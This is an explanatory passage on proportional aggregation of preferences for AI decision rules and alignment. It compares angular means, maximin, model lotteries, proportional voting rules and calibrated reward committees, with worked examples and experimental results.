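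Suppose that the differences point in all directions equally often. Two rules whose arrows are φ degrees apart disagree when the difference falls in either of two opposite wedges, each φ degrees wide. Together the wedges cover 2φ of the 360 degrees, so

agreement = 1 − φ/180.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, prove this formula for any number of attributes.

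If the 80% group's arrow points at 0° and the 20% group's at 120°, the groups agree on a third of the comparisons and disagree on the other two thirds. A consensus rule at an angle θ between them differs from the majority on θ/180 of all comparisons. The minority gets its way on exactly those comparisons, so it wins θ/120 of the disputes.

The arithmetic mean averages the arrows, weighted by group size. Its coordinates are 0.8 + 0.2 × cos 120° = 0.7 and 0.2 × sin 120° = 0.173, which puts it at 13.9°. The angular mean minimises the weighted sum of squared angles, 0.8θ² + 0.2(120 − θ)². The sum is smallest where 0.8θ = 0.2(120 − θ), at θ = 24°. Maximin minimises the larger of the two angles, which puts it halfway between the arrows, at 60°.

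| Consensus rule | Angle from majority | Majority's satisfaction | Minority's satisfaction | Disputes won by minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's own rule | 0° | 100% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Arithmetic mean | 13.9° | 92.3% | 41.1% | 11.6% |
| Angular mean | 24° | 86.7% | 46.7% | 20% |
| Maximin | 60° | 66.7% | 66.7% | 50% |

The angular mean gives the minority a share of the disputes exactly equal to its share of the agents, while maximin gives it half, and would do so even if the minority were only 1% of the agents.

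Average satisfaction is highest under the majority's own rule, because each step towards the minority lowers four agents' satisfaction by as much as it raises one agent's. The Nash criterion also selects the majority's rule. The minority starts with a third of the majority's satisfaction, so a small step towards the minority raises its satisfaction by three times the percentage by which the majority's falls. This isn't enough to outweigh the majority's having four times as many members. If satisfaction were measured only on the disputed comparisons, the Nash criterion would select the angular mean. Counting the comparisons on which everyone agrees can therefore change how much influence a minority gets.

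### Why averaging favours the majority

Averaging weights can give a minority less than proportional influence, even though each group's arrow counts according to its size. This is because only the part of the minority's arrow at right angles to the majority's can turn the mean. That part is 87% of the arrow's length when the groups are 120° apart and 17% when they are 170° apart. The table shows the effect for a minority of 20%.

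| Angle between the groups | Disputes won by minority | Minority's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 19.6% | 86.6% |
| 60° | 18.2% | 72.7% |
| 90° | 15.6% | 57.8% |
| 120° | 11.6% | 41.1% |
| 150° | 6.0% | 21.7% |
| 170° | 1.9% | 7.4% |

Feffer and colleagues found that averaging gives minorities of every size they considered too little influence. The minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

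Groups can also gain influence by misreporting their arrows. If the minority reports 120°, the majority can bring the mean exactly onto its true arrow by reporting one 12.5° further from the minority. The minority can gain much less, since its best lie against an honest majority raises its share of the disputes only from 11.6% to 12.1%.

When both groups lie, there is only one equilibrium, meaning a pair of reports that neither group has a reason to change. The majority exaggerates by 14.5° and the minority reports 90°. The mean is then the majority's own rule, so the minority wins no disputes. Feffer and colleagues prove that every such equilibrium gives the majority all the disputes. An equilibrium exists exactly when the angle between the groups is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share. This limit is 165.5° for a minority of 20% and 125.1° for one of 45%.

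This model assumes that everyone in a group has the same preferences, knows what the other group reports and can choose an arrow directly. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members don't need to coordinate, because each has the same reason to exaggerate.

Taking the median of each weight separately removes the incentive to lie, but it lets the majority win every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one agent at random and using that agent's rule is proportional and gives agents no reason to lie, though critics object that it leaves too much to chance.

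The angular mean doesn't solve the problem of lying. If the majority exaggerates by 30°, the reported arrows are 150° apart. The angular mean lies a fifth of the way from the majority's reported arrow to the minority's, which is 30°, so it lands on the majority's true arrow. Under maximin, either group can gain by exaggerating, whatever its size. The majority can move the result from 60° to almost 30°, and the minority can move it to almost 90°.

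### What the angular mean guarantees

With more than two groups, it is not obvious that one fixed rule can give all of them enough influence. *The End Justifies the Mean* proves that the angular mean can, under a test called individual proportionality. A group with a share α_i of the population must agree with the consensus rule on at least a fraction α_i of all comparisons. The rule's level is

level = min over i of (s_i / α_i),

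where s_i is the satisfaction of group i. The rule passes if its level is at least 1.

In the 80/20 example, maximin fails this test because the majority is due 80% and gets 66.7%, for a level of 0.83. The majority's own rule passes with a level of 1.25 even though the minority loses every dispute, because the minority is due only 20% and already agrees with the majority on a third of the comparisons. The paper calls these agreements free wins and defines a version of the test for two groups that counts only the contested comparisons, so each group is due its share of the disputes. The angular mean is the only rule in the example that passes this version, since any other angle gives one group less than its share.

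The two versions coincide when the groups oppose each other completely, because there are no free wins. The arithmetic mean is then the majority's own rule, with a level of 0, the lowest possible. The angular mean lies 36° from the majority and 144° from the minority, so the minority agrees with it on exactly 20% of the comparisons.

The theorem covers any number of groups and attributes, provided that the differences between options point in all directions equally often. By the agreement formula, it is enough to show that the angular mean is never more than (1 − α_i) × 180° from group i. In two dimensions, a proof by contradiction is short:

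1. Suppose that the angular mean is D degrees from group i, with D greater than (1 − α_i) × 180.
2. Turn the rule away from group i by 360 × α_i degrees. This takes it past the point opposite the group, so it approaches the group from the other side.
3. At the angular mean, the weighted angles to the groups on its two sides balance. Using this balance, one can calculate that the turn changes the weighted sum of squared angles by at most 720 × α_i × ((1 − α_i) × 180 − D).
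4. This change is negative, so the original rule did not minimise the sum and was not the angular mean.

For more attributes, the paper uses a theorem that compares triangles on a sphere with flat ones.

No formula gives the angular mean directly when there are many groups. A computer can search for it step by step, starting from the arithmetic mean, but the search may stop at a local minimum. A small error has a limited effect, because a rule 5° away from the angular mean lowers a group's satisfaction by at most 5/180, or 2.8 percentage points.

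The guarantee concerns the long run, so a group could get its share over a year and still lose badly in many individual batches of options, such as the ten pantries that might receive today's donation. *The End Justifies the Mean* also considers the lowest level within each batch, averaged over batches, and proves that no fixed linear rule can always keep this average at 1. This is because the options in a batch sometimes lie almost on a straight line. Any linear rule then ranks them in one of two opposite orders, apart from rare near-ties, so one of two opposed groups gets nothing.

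Larger batches reduce the problem. For an even number m of options and n groups, the average per-batch level falls short of the long-run level by at most

(1 / smallest α) × √(ln n / m).

In the 80/20 example, this is 0.13 for batches of 1,000 options and 1.3 for batches of ten. A rule with a long-run level of 1 therefore has no guarantee for batches of ten.

### Results on three data sets

The actual gap is much smaller in the paper's experiments, which use weights learned from real comparisons. The agents are the 19 food-rescue stakeholders, 404 people who compared hypothetical patients waiting for a kidney, and 137 countries in the Moral Machine survey. Each agent counts as a group with a share of 1/n. The experiments also include the geometric median, which minimises the weighted sum of distances to the agents' arrows rather than the weighted sum of squared distances. The last column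 gives the per-batch level for batches of ten options.

| Data | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median | Angular mean | Angular mean per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food rescue, all 7 attributes | 11 | 11 | 11 | 9.8 |
| Kidney, all 8 attributes | 134 | 132 | 135 | 112 |
| Moral Machine, all 24 attributes | 111 | 111 | 111 | 98 |
| Food rescue, 2 attributes | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Kidney, 2 attributes | 0.3 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
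| Moral Machine, 2 attributes | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The choice of rule hardly matters when all the attributes are used, because the arithmetic and angular means are never more than 1.2° apart. The average angle between two agents is 21° in the Moral Machine data and about 60° in the other two data sets. To create more conflict, the experimenters kept only the two attributes on which the agents' directions varied most, such as a patient's past alcoholism and criminal record. The arithmetic mean then failed the proportionality test on two of the three data sets, while the angular mean passed on all three.

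These levels look less impressive when divided by the number of agents, which gives the satisfaction of the worst-served agent. With all the attributes, the angular mean satisfies that agent 58% of the time in food rescue and 81% in the Moral Machine, but only 33% in the kidney data, which is worse than a coin toss would do. With two attributes, the kidney figure falls to 0.8% of comparisons. The rule still passes, with a level of 3.3, because one person among 404 is due only about 0.25%.

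A test with equal shares also can't reveal the conflict with maximin. When every α_i is 1/n, the level is n times the lowest satisfaction, so a maximin rule would score at least as high as any of the three linear rules in the table.

Another experiment gave the agents random shares. The angular mean's long-run level stayed above 1 on all three two-attribute data sets, but its per-batch level fell to 0.8 on the kidney data. On the Moral Machine data, the arithmetic mean's long-run level was 2.4 and the angular mean's was 1.5, so the angular mean does not always do best, although the theorem guarantees that it passes.

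The main experiments used simulated options, with all directions equally likely, but real attributes are often correlated, as low income and high poverty are among the areas that food pantries serve. The angular mean also remained proportional in tests with options concentrated along one direction, which is encouraging because the theorem does not cover such cases.

### Giving each group's favourite a proportional chance

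*The End Justifies the Mean* takes each group's preferences and size as known, but the comparisons used to train language models often come without any record of who belongs to which group. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to achieve proportionality without that information, for a policy that chooses at random among M responses.

They define a group as everyone with the same favourite response. If a fraction w_k of people like response k best, population-proportional alignment requires

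π(k) ≥ α × w_k for every response k,

where π(k) is the probability that the policy gives response k. An α of 1 means that every favourite appears at least as often as its group's size warrants. The requirement ignores second choices, so it doesn't distinguish a compromise that everyone likes second best from a response that everyone else hates.

You can't always work out the sizes of groups from pairwise comparisons. Suppose that two thirds of people prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer X to Z, and two thirds prefer Y to Z. It may be that two thirds rank the responses X, Y, Z and the rest rank them Z, Y, X, in which case nobody likes Y best. But the population may also consist of three equal groups with the rankings X, Y, Z; Y, X, Z; and Z, X, Y, in which case a third of people like Y best.

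The comparisons do set an upper limit on each group. Everyone whose favourite is X prefers it to every other response, so this group cannot be larger than the smallest fraction of people who prefer X to any one rival. Kim and colleagues call this limit u and make each response's probability proportional to it:

π(k) = u_k / (u_1 + … + u_M).

In the example, the limits are 2/3 for X and 1/3 each for Y and Z, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The formula guarantees that α is at least one divided by the sum of the limits, which is 3/4 here, and α is exactly 3/4 for both possible populations. With only two responses, the limits equal the group sizes, so if the population is split 80/20, the policy gives the responses probabilities of 80% and 20%.

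With many responses, the guarantee can be weak. If every pair of responses is tied, half the people may rank one response first while the other half rank it last. Kim and colleagues use this case to prove that no method based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for M responses, which is 20% for ten.

The method also limits what a group can gain by lying. A group that makes up a share w of the population can raise its favourite's probability to at most (1 + w)/2, which is 60% for a fifth of the population. This limit is loose, but it stops a minority from deciding every outcome.

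Proportionality conflicts with majority rule when most people prefer one response to each of its rivals. A majoritarian rule then always gives that response, but a proportional rule must sometimes give the others. Kim and colleagues let developers choose a compromise by multiplying each u_k by e^(βu_k). Setting β = 0 leaves the method unchanged, and as β grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest limit.

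They first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They then trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on simulated preferences among ten colours, and on two tasks with a population split 80/20 between two groups. The groups wanted different levels of expertise (primary school or PhD) in one task and different styles (friendly or unfriendly) in the other. The table compares their method at β = 0 with standard training, which is RLHF for the films and, for the rest, direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The win rate is the probability that people prefer the policy's choice to a random film or to the original model's response.

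| Test | α, proportional method | α, standard method | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.49 | 0 | 60% | 78% |
| Colours | 0.09 | 0.00 | 62% | 86% |
| Expertise | 0.14 | 0.13 | 76% | 77% |
| Style | 0.50 | 0.38 | 84% | 85% |

On films and colours, the method makes results more proportional but greatly reduces general approval. In the 80/20 tasks, approval falls only a little, but the gain in α is small for expertise and moderate for style. These tasks have only two groups, so an α of 1 is possible in theory, but the trained models fall well short of it. If the minority was the worse-served group, an α of 0.14 means it got the expertise level it wanted in only about 3% of responses instead of 20%. Part of the shortfall may be measurement error, since Kim and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge which group each response suited.

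### Whether numbers should count

The argument for giving larger groups more influence is that every person should count equally. In the 80/20 example with 1,000 agents, moving from the angular mean to maximin raises the satisfaction of 200 people by 20 percentage points and lowers that of 800 people by the same amount. A single newcomer whose arrow points at 180° would then move maximin from 60° to 90° and lower the majority's satisfaction from 66.7% to 50%. Aziz and colleagues also object that, under the egalitarian rule, anyone with exactly the same preferences as another voter can stay at home without changing the result. They propose that voting should always benefit the voter at least slightly, a requirement the egalitarian rule fails.

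But a need is no less pressing when few people have it. Aziz and colleagues accept that it makes sense to treat a like-minded group as one person when a club has to offer its members important training, but they think a group's size should count when citizens divide a public budget or a broadcaster divides airtime. Chakraborty and colleagues take the egalitarian side for language models, citing the economist Amartya Sen's work on social choice.

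Group sizes in a data set can also depend on who happened to be recruited. A rule that counted Moral Machine respondents equally would give more influence to countries where more people took the survey. Proportional influence may still leave a minority badly served. Under the angular mean, the 20% group agrees with only 46.7% of decisions, less than the 50% it could expect from coin tosses, and the disputes it wins may be trivial.

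Under maximin, a group's size makes no difference only if the groups' preferences are already known. When they have to be learned, small groups supply less data. Mukherjee and colleagues showed this problem in a film-review experiment. They also distinguish the group with the lowest reward from the smallest group, since the two may differ. If a majority has the lowest reward, maximin favors the majority.

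One compromise is to set a minimum satisfaction for every agent, then choose the rule with the highest average satisfaction that meets it. In the 80/20 example, a minimum of 50% puts that rule at 30°. The majority's satisfaction is then 83.3% and the minority's is 50%, and the minority wins a quarter of the disputes. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and no linear rule in this example can meet one above 66.7%.

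## Using several models when one is not enough

When two agents disagree about the only comparison, every model leaves one of them with nothing, so no single model is proportional. A coin toss between their two models gives each agent an even chance of winning. Groups can also let the agents' models vote on each decision, or replace the consensus model with a small committee of models.

### Drawing a model at random

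A lottery over models draws the model to be used with fixed probabilities. Suppose that it draws each agent's favourite model with probability 1/n. Agent i then gets its best attainable satisfaction with probability 1/n, and at least zero otherwise, so

expected satisfaction of agent i ≥ (1/n) × (max over g in F of s_i(g)).

The right-hand side is the agent's proportional share. The guarantee holds for every model class and any stakes, because it requires only that satisfaction is never negative.

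*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) gives an example of another use for a lottery. Three agents must share one of three options, here treated as models, and each demands a minimum.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Minimum demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Agent 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Agent 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

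Every agent's proportional share is 1/3, but every model gives some agent only 0.2. Drawing the models with equal probability gives the agents 0.6, 0.57 and 0.47, which is proportional but leaves agent 2 below its minimum. Probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15% give the agents 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, and all three accept. Agent 3's 0.32 is slightly below 1/3, so a lottery that everyone accepts need not be proportional.

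Sometimes no lottery can satisfy every agent, as when two agents like opposite options and each insists on its own at least 60% of the time. Choo and colleagues give a procedure that finds a lottery that every agent accepts or proves that none exists, using only yes-or-no reactions to proposed lotteries. It works out an agent's exact requirement only after that agent rejects a proposal. When no lottery suits everyone, finding the one that the most agents accept is NP-hard, even if all the utilities are known.

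### The best lottery as a game

The maximin lottery is the one whose lowest expected satisfaction is highest. We can find it by imagining a zero-sum game. A chooser picks a model, an adversary picks an agent, and the adversary pays the chooser that agent's normalised satisfaction under the model. Both may randomise. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that

max over lotteries p of (min over i of Σ p(f) r_i(f)) = min over weights λ of (max over f of Σ λ_i r_i(f)),

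where the sum on the left runs over models and the one on the right over agents. The weights λ are the probabilities with which the adversary picks each agent.

In the example with three models, the chooser's best lottery has probabilities of about 30%, 27% and 43%, and gives every agent 0.546. The adversary does best by picking the agents with probabilities of 43%, 22% and 35%. Under those weights all three models average 0.546, so no lottery can raise the lowest agent above 0.546.

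The game gives another proof that a proportional lottery always exists. Whatever weights the adversary chooses, at least one agent has a weight of 1/n or more, and that agent's favourite model earns the chooser at least 1/n. The game's value is exactly 1/n when the class contains only the agents' favourite models and each is worthless to every other agent.

### Finding the lottery by reweighting

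Repeated reweighting, which does not reliably identify a single maximin model, does find a nearly optimal lottery:

1. Give every agent a weight of 1.
2. Find the model with the highest weighted sum of satisfactions.
3. Multiply each agent's weight by e^(−η r_i), where r_i is its satisfaction under that model and η is a step size. Agents who fare well lose more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then draw one of the T models with equal probability.

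On the ten pairs, suppose that each match multiplies an agent's weight by 0.9.

| Round | Weights of A, B and C | Best model | Pairs matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Majority model | 8, 10, 4 |
| 2 | 0.43, 0.35, 0.66 | Majority model | 8, 10, 4 |
| 3 | 0.19, 0.12, 0.43 | C's own model | 2, 4, 10 |

After three rounds, the lottery gives the agents 6, 8 and 6 on average. This is optimal because A and C can never have more than 12 between them. One well-chosen model can do equally well here. But if the class contains only the agents' own models, the best single model is B's, which gives the worst-off agent 4. The lottery still reaches 6 in that case because the majority model is B's own.

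In general, a suitable step size brings every agent's expected satisfaction to within √(ln n / 2T) of the game's value. For 19 agents, about 590 rounds guarantee a gap of at most 5 percentage points. The proof follows the total weight. Let v be the value of the game. In each round, the best model has a weighted average of at least v, and a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, shows that the total weight shrinks at least by the factor e^(−ηv + η²/8). After T rounds the total is at most n × e^(−ηTv + η²T/8). An agent with an average satisfaction of s has a weight of e^(−ηTs), which cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms gives

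s ≥ v − ln n / (ηT) − η/8,

and η = √(8 ln n / T) makes the loss as small as possible.

When a model can decide each pair separately, step 2 is a weighted majority vote, so the best lottery is easy to approximate even though finding the best single model is intractable. For linear scoring rules, step 2 is a hard problem. If the search comes within δ of the best weighted average, the lottery loses at most another δ.

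### Whether a fair draw is enough

One objection to a lottery is that agents get the model drawn, not the average. Under the maximin lottery in the example, agent 3 has a 57% chance of getting a model that gives it a utility of only 0.2. Choo and colleagues assume that agents judge a lottery by its expected utility, but a cautious agent might not.

One reply is that any fixed model in the example would also leave someone with 0.2, and would do so with certainty. The group could also draw again for every decision, so that good and bad luck average out. If an agent has an even chance of winning each of 1,000 decisions, the probability that it wins 45% or fewer is at most e^(−2 × 1000 × 0.05²), or about 0.7%. But averaging doesn't help an agent who cares about one decision far more than the rest, such as a patient waiting for a kidney. Another option is to exclude every model that leaves an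 agent below some floor, though in the example a floor of 0.3 would exclude all three models.

Redrawing also misses chances to compromise. If each agent's favourite pantry is everyone else's last choice, and all of them rank the same pantry second, a draw among their favourite models never selects the shared second choice.

### Letting the models vote

Virtual democracy can find such compromises because every agent's model votes on every decision. But ordinary majority voting doesn't take past decisions into account. In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Peters imagines that 60% of the people rating a chatbot's responses dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them. If the raters vote separately on each prompt, the majority wins every time. A proportional rule would account for earlier wins and include emojis on about 40% of prompts.

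*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (journal version 2026) makes this idea precise for n voters and T rounds. In each round, every voter may approve any number of options, including none. A group agrees in a round if all its members approve some common option. Suppose a group agrees in k rounds and has at least ℓ × n/k members. Proportional justified representation (PJR) then requires that at least ℓ of the T decisions each have the approval of at least one member. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires that a single member approve at least ℓ of the decisions. The weak versions of PJR and EJR apply only to groups that agree in every round.

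The difference matters in the paper's example of four voters and eight rounds.

| | Rounds 1–6 | Rounds 7–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a or b | a or b |
| Voter 2 | a or c | a or c |
| Voter 3 | d | e |
| Voter 4 | d | f |

Voters 1 and 2 are half the electorate and both approve a in every round, so they are due four decisions. Voters 3 and 4 agree in six rounds and are due three. The sequence b, b, c, c, d, d, e, f passes PJR because four of its decisions please voter 1 or voter 2. It fails EJR because each of them approves only two. The sequence d, d, d, d, a, a, a, a passes both tests and gives every voter four decisions they approve.

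A single voter who approves something in every round counts as a group of one, so even weak PJR guarantees that the voter will approve of at least T/n of the decisions, rounded down. Voting can therefore protect individuals even when no single model in a class is proportional. It also gives like-minded groups influence in proportion to their size. Nobody has to identify the groups, and voting does not need the assumption about the options that the angular mean's guarantee requires.

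Two of the paper's rules charge each decision to the voters who approve the chosen option. Sequential Phragmén, adapted from a Swedish voting method of the 1890s, divides a load of 1 per decision among these voters. It picks the option that minimizes the highest load any of them carries. The method of equal shares gives each voter a budget of 1 and sets the price of a decision at n/T. It picks the option whose supporters can cover that price with the smallest maximum payment per person.

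Suppose three voters want no emojis, two want emojis, and there are five rounds. Each decision then costs 1 under equal shares. The middle columns show the load that each option's supporters would reach under Phragmén's rule if that option won.

| Round | Load without emojis | Load with emojis | Phragmén picks | Equal shares picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Without | Without |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | With | Without |
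| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | Without | Without |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Without (tie) | With |
| 5 | 4/3 | 1 | With | With |

Both rules split the decisions three to two. Under equal shares, each majority member pays 1/3 for each of the first three decisions and then has no money left. Each minority member then pays 1/2 for each of the last two. The minority has to wait until the fourth decision, which would matter if the process stopped early.

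Proportional approval voting, the paper's third rule, picks the whole sequence of decisions at once. A voter who approves u decisions contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u, and the rule maximises the sum over voters. In the emoji example, giving the majority three decisions and the minority two scores 8.5, while giving the majority all five scores 6.85.

| Rule | Must know in advance | PJR | Weak EJR | EJR |
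|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing | Yes | No | No |
| Equal shares | Number of rounds | No | Yes | No |
| Proportional approval voting | All votes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Equal shares fails PJR because a group may agree only in the early rounds. In one example, voter 1 approves option a in the first three of six rounds and nothing afterwards, while voters 2 and 3 always approve b. Voters 2 and 3 split the price of b, so each pays less than voter 1 would pay for a, and b wins the early rounds. By the time the pair has spent its budget, voter 1 still has money but no longer approves any option.

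No proportional rule in this setting can remove every incentive to lie. Under rules that work round by round, the order of the decisions can also change the result.

### Votes by country models and by people

The paper's Moral Machine experiment trained one model for each of 197 countries and had the models vote in 100 rounds. For comparison, it also trained a combined model on 100 responses from each country. On randomly chosen options, nearly all the methods gave similar results. The experiment then drew options from the 500 (out of 240,000) that the country models ranked most differently. The table gives results for rounds with 100 options, where each country approved only its favourite. A country's utility is the fraction of decisions it approves.

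| Method | Average utility | Utility at 25th percentile | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals wins | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Combined model | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Proportional approval voting | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Sequential Phragmén | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Equal shares | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Taking turns | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The combined model made the same decision as simple approval voting in 87% of rounds, but agreed with the proportional rules in only 61–76%. Training on equal amounts of data from every country therefore did not stop it from favouring the most popular view. Taking turns, which resembles drawing a favourite model at random, did worst on every measure.

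*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* describes the Gini index of the proportional rules as much smaller, but here it falls only from 0.16 or 0.17 to 0.15, and average utility drops by 7 to 9 points. With 197 voters and 100 rounds, the axioms also guarantee nothing to any single country.

Real ballots from the 2022 general election in Shasta County, California, give stronger evidence. The paper used votes from 41 voting districts, which averaged 32 issues and 1,682 voters each. Compared with picking the most popular option on every issue, proportional approval voting raised utility at the 25th percentile from 0.25 to 0.34 and lowered average utility only from 0.60 to 0.58.

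### Committees of reward functions

Keeping a model for every agent is impractical when there are thousands of agents, or when nobody recorded who made which comparison. *Proportional Representation in Artificial Intelligence* (Fazli and Alipour, 2026) surveys the alternative of using a small committee of reward functions that together reproduce the population's preferences. The idea comes from *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025). If 60% of people prefer response X to response Y, reward functions with 60% of the committee's weight should score X higher. A committee is ε-calibrated if the squared difference between the share of people and the share of weight averages at most ε.

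The committee can be small however large the population. Suppose we draw k people at random and give their reward functions equal weight. If a fraction p of the population prefers X, the expected squared gap between the committee's share and the population's is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one draw does no worse than this average, so some committee of 25 has an ε of 0.01 or less, equivalent to a typical gap of 10 percentage points or less. But this argument needs people's reward functions, which are unknown. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated committee is intractable even when there is only one prompt and the vote shares are known exactly.

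A calibrated committee is closely related to the lottery over agents' favourite models. Suppose the group draws one of the committee's reward functions for each comparison, with probability proportional to its weight. If the committee is perfectly calibrated, each agent's expected satisfaction is the same as if the group had drawn a random agent's reward function, so every agent gets its proportional share. If the committee is ε-calibrated, an agent's expected satisfaction is lower by at most √ε.

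In practice, Halpern and colleagues train one reward model on the vote shares, train the next on the errors that remain, readjust the weights, and repeat. They tested committees of up to eight models, all built on Llama-3-8B, on four data sets. Committees of two to four already had a lower calibration error on new prompts than the best possible single reward function, and the gains tapered off at about six. That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds, because a single function has to give all its weight to one side, so its squared error on a 60/40 split is at least 0.16.

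As in the earlier example with responses X, Y and Z, vote shares on pairs don't determine how many people rank each response first. A committee can therefore match the vote share on every pair exactly and still have no member that ranks Y first, even if a third of the population does.

Halpern and colleagues also propose removing reward functions that disagree too often with the population, because these might give high reward to something most people would reject. They prove that the remaining committee can stay nearly calibrated. But an outlier may be the only member that reflects the worst-off agent's preferences.

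### What comparisons of single decisions miss

Lotteries, votes and committees all rely on preferences learned from comparisons, but some preferences don't show up in comparisons. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* gives the example of someone who wants benefits spread evenly. Two goods must go to recipients a and b, and this person wants each recipient to get one. They can't say who should get the first good without knowing who gets the second. If the second goes to b, they want the first to go to a, and if the second goes to a, they want the first to go to b. The two cases are equally likely and equally important, so these preferences cancel out and the comparison shows no preference between a and b.

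The paper proves that adding such a priority to a person's other priorities changes only how consistent their answers seem, so no amount of data from these comparisons can reveal the priority's weight. Suppose a person puts 90% weight on an even spread and 10% on favouring a relative, recipient a. Their answers reflect only the wish to favour the relative, and the learned rule gives both goods to a. This rule has a loss of 0.85, where the best rule has a loss of 0 and the worst has a loss of 0.90.

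Some fairness priorities do affect the answers, but in a misleading way. Under the paper's assumptions about how people weigh the possible cases, someone who wants *a* to receive 55% of the goods and *b* 45% will lean towards *a* in both comparisons. A standard learning method then gives *a* all the goods, although an even split would be much closer to the 55–45 target.

The examples are deliberately tiny, and the paper doesn't measure how often the problem arises in practice. Proportional voting does not solve it, because Phragmén's rule keeps an account for each voter, not for each pantry that might receive food. Human voters could look at past donations before voting again, but training on isolated comparisons doesn't teach a model to do so. The paper proposes asking people directly about their priorities for the whole rule and using the answers to interpret their comparisons, but leaves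 the method for future work.

### What the alternatives cost

A single readable rule is easier to explain than any of these alternatives. An optimal lottery never needs more than n models, so a group can publish them all with their probabilities. But if a pantry manager asks why a donation went elsewhere, the best answer may be that the draw selected another model. Under proportional voting, each decision depends on who won earlier ones, so two identical donations can go to different places. A committee of neural networks is even harder to inspect.

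Voting can also produce inconsistent decisions. If different agents win different votes, a group may prefer pantry A to B, B to C and C to A, which a single scoring rule never does. Requiring consistency can remove the guarantee. In *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making*, Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron (2023) adapt Phragmén's rule and proportional approval voting to decisions with constraints, and prove that the rules keep their strong guarantees only if the constraints form a matroid, a structure in which making room for one new choice never requires giving up more than one old one. Independent decisions meet this condition, but rankings and logically connected judgements generally don't, because reversing one answer can force changes to several others.

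Peters describes a similar problem for language models that vote on each token of a shared text. A model instructed to add emojis may lose hundreds of votes and then stop voting for them because the text so far contains none.

He also points out that running n language models takes at least n times as much compute as running one. For 19 food-rescue stakeholders whose models have seven weights each, the extra compute is negligible. A lottery may need hundreds of rounds of fitting beforehand, but only one model runs for each decision. Committee training time grows in proportion to the number of reward models. Proportional approval voting is NP-hard to compute exactly, and the election study left out districts with more than 10,000 voters because the computation took too long. A local search that changes one decision at a time runs in polynomial time and still satisfies EJR.

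## Testing the guarantees on unseen examples

The maximin model agrees with each agent on at least six of the ten pairs. This result covers only those pairs, but a consensus model is meant to decide comparisons that nobody has answered. The generalisation gap is the difference between an agent's satisfaction on the examples used to choose the model and on new ones.

New examples can differ from the old ones in three ways. Suppose a food-rescue group chooses a model using comparisons from last spring. If next week's donations resemble the spring's, the comparisons will be new but of the same kind. If a supermarket starts to donate frozen meals, which only some pantries can store, the comparisons will be of a different kind. If a volunteer joins in the autumn, the model has to serve an agent whose preferences weren't used to choose it. More answers from the original agents narrow the gap for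 ordinary donations, but they may help little with frozen meals or the new volunteer.

### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose that each agent's m comparisons are independent random draws from the kind that the model will face. Let s be an agent's true satisfaction under a model and ŝ its satisfaction on the sample. If someone fixed the model before seeing the sample, Hoeffding's inequality gives

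P(|ŝ − s| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

A search for the maximin model looks at every model in the class and picks one that does well on the sample, so the bound has to cover them all at once. With |F| models and n agents there are |F| × n satisfactions, and the probability that at least one is off by more than ε is at most 2|F|n × exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated risk δ and solving for m gives

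m ≥ ln(2|F|n/δ) / (2ε²).

With this many comparisons from each agent, every satisfaction measured on the sample is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ.

The chosen model's true minimum is then at most 2ε below that of the best model in the class. For example, suppose ε is 5 percentage points and the best model has a true minimum of 60%. Its minimum on the sample is at least 55%. The search picks a model whose sample minimum is at least as high, so the chosen model's true minimum is at least 50%.

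Five yes-or-no attributes allow 120 orders of importance and 32 sets of preferred values, which makes 3,840 lexicographic models. For ten agents and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula requires 2,849 comparisons from each agent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Comparisons per agent |
|---|---|
| 3,840 models, ten agents, ε = δ = 0.05 | 2,849 |
| 20 agents | 2,988 |
| Seven attributes (645,120 models) | 3,874 |
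| δ = 0.01 | 3,171 |
| ε = 0.10 | 713 |

The number of comparisons needed from each agent grows only logarithmically with the number of agents and models, so adding more of either increases it only slightly. Halving ε, however, quadruples it. If each of the ten agents answers only 45 comparisons, ε rises to 0.40 and the guarantee is nearly worthless.

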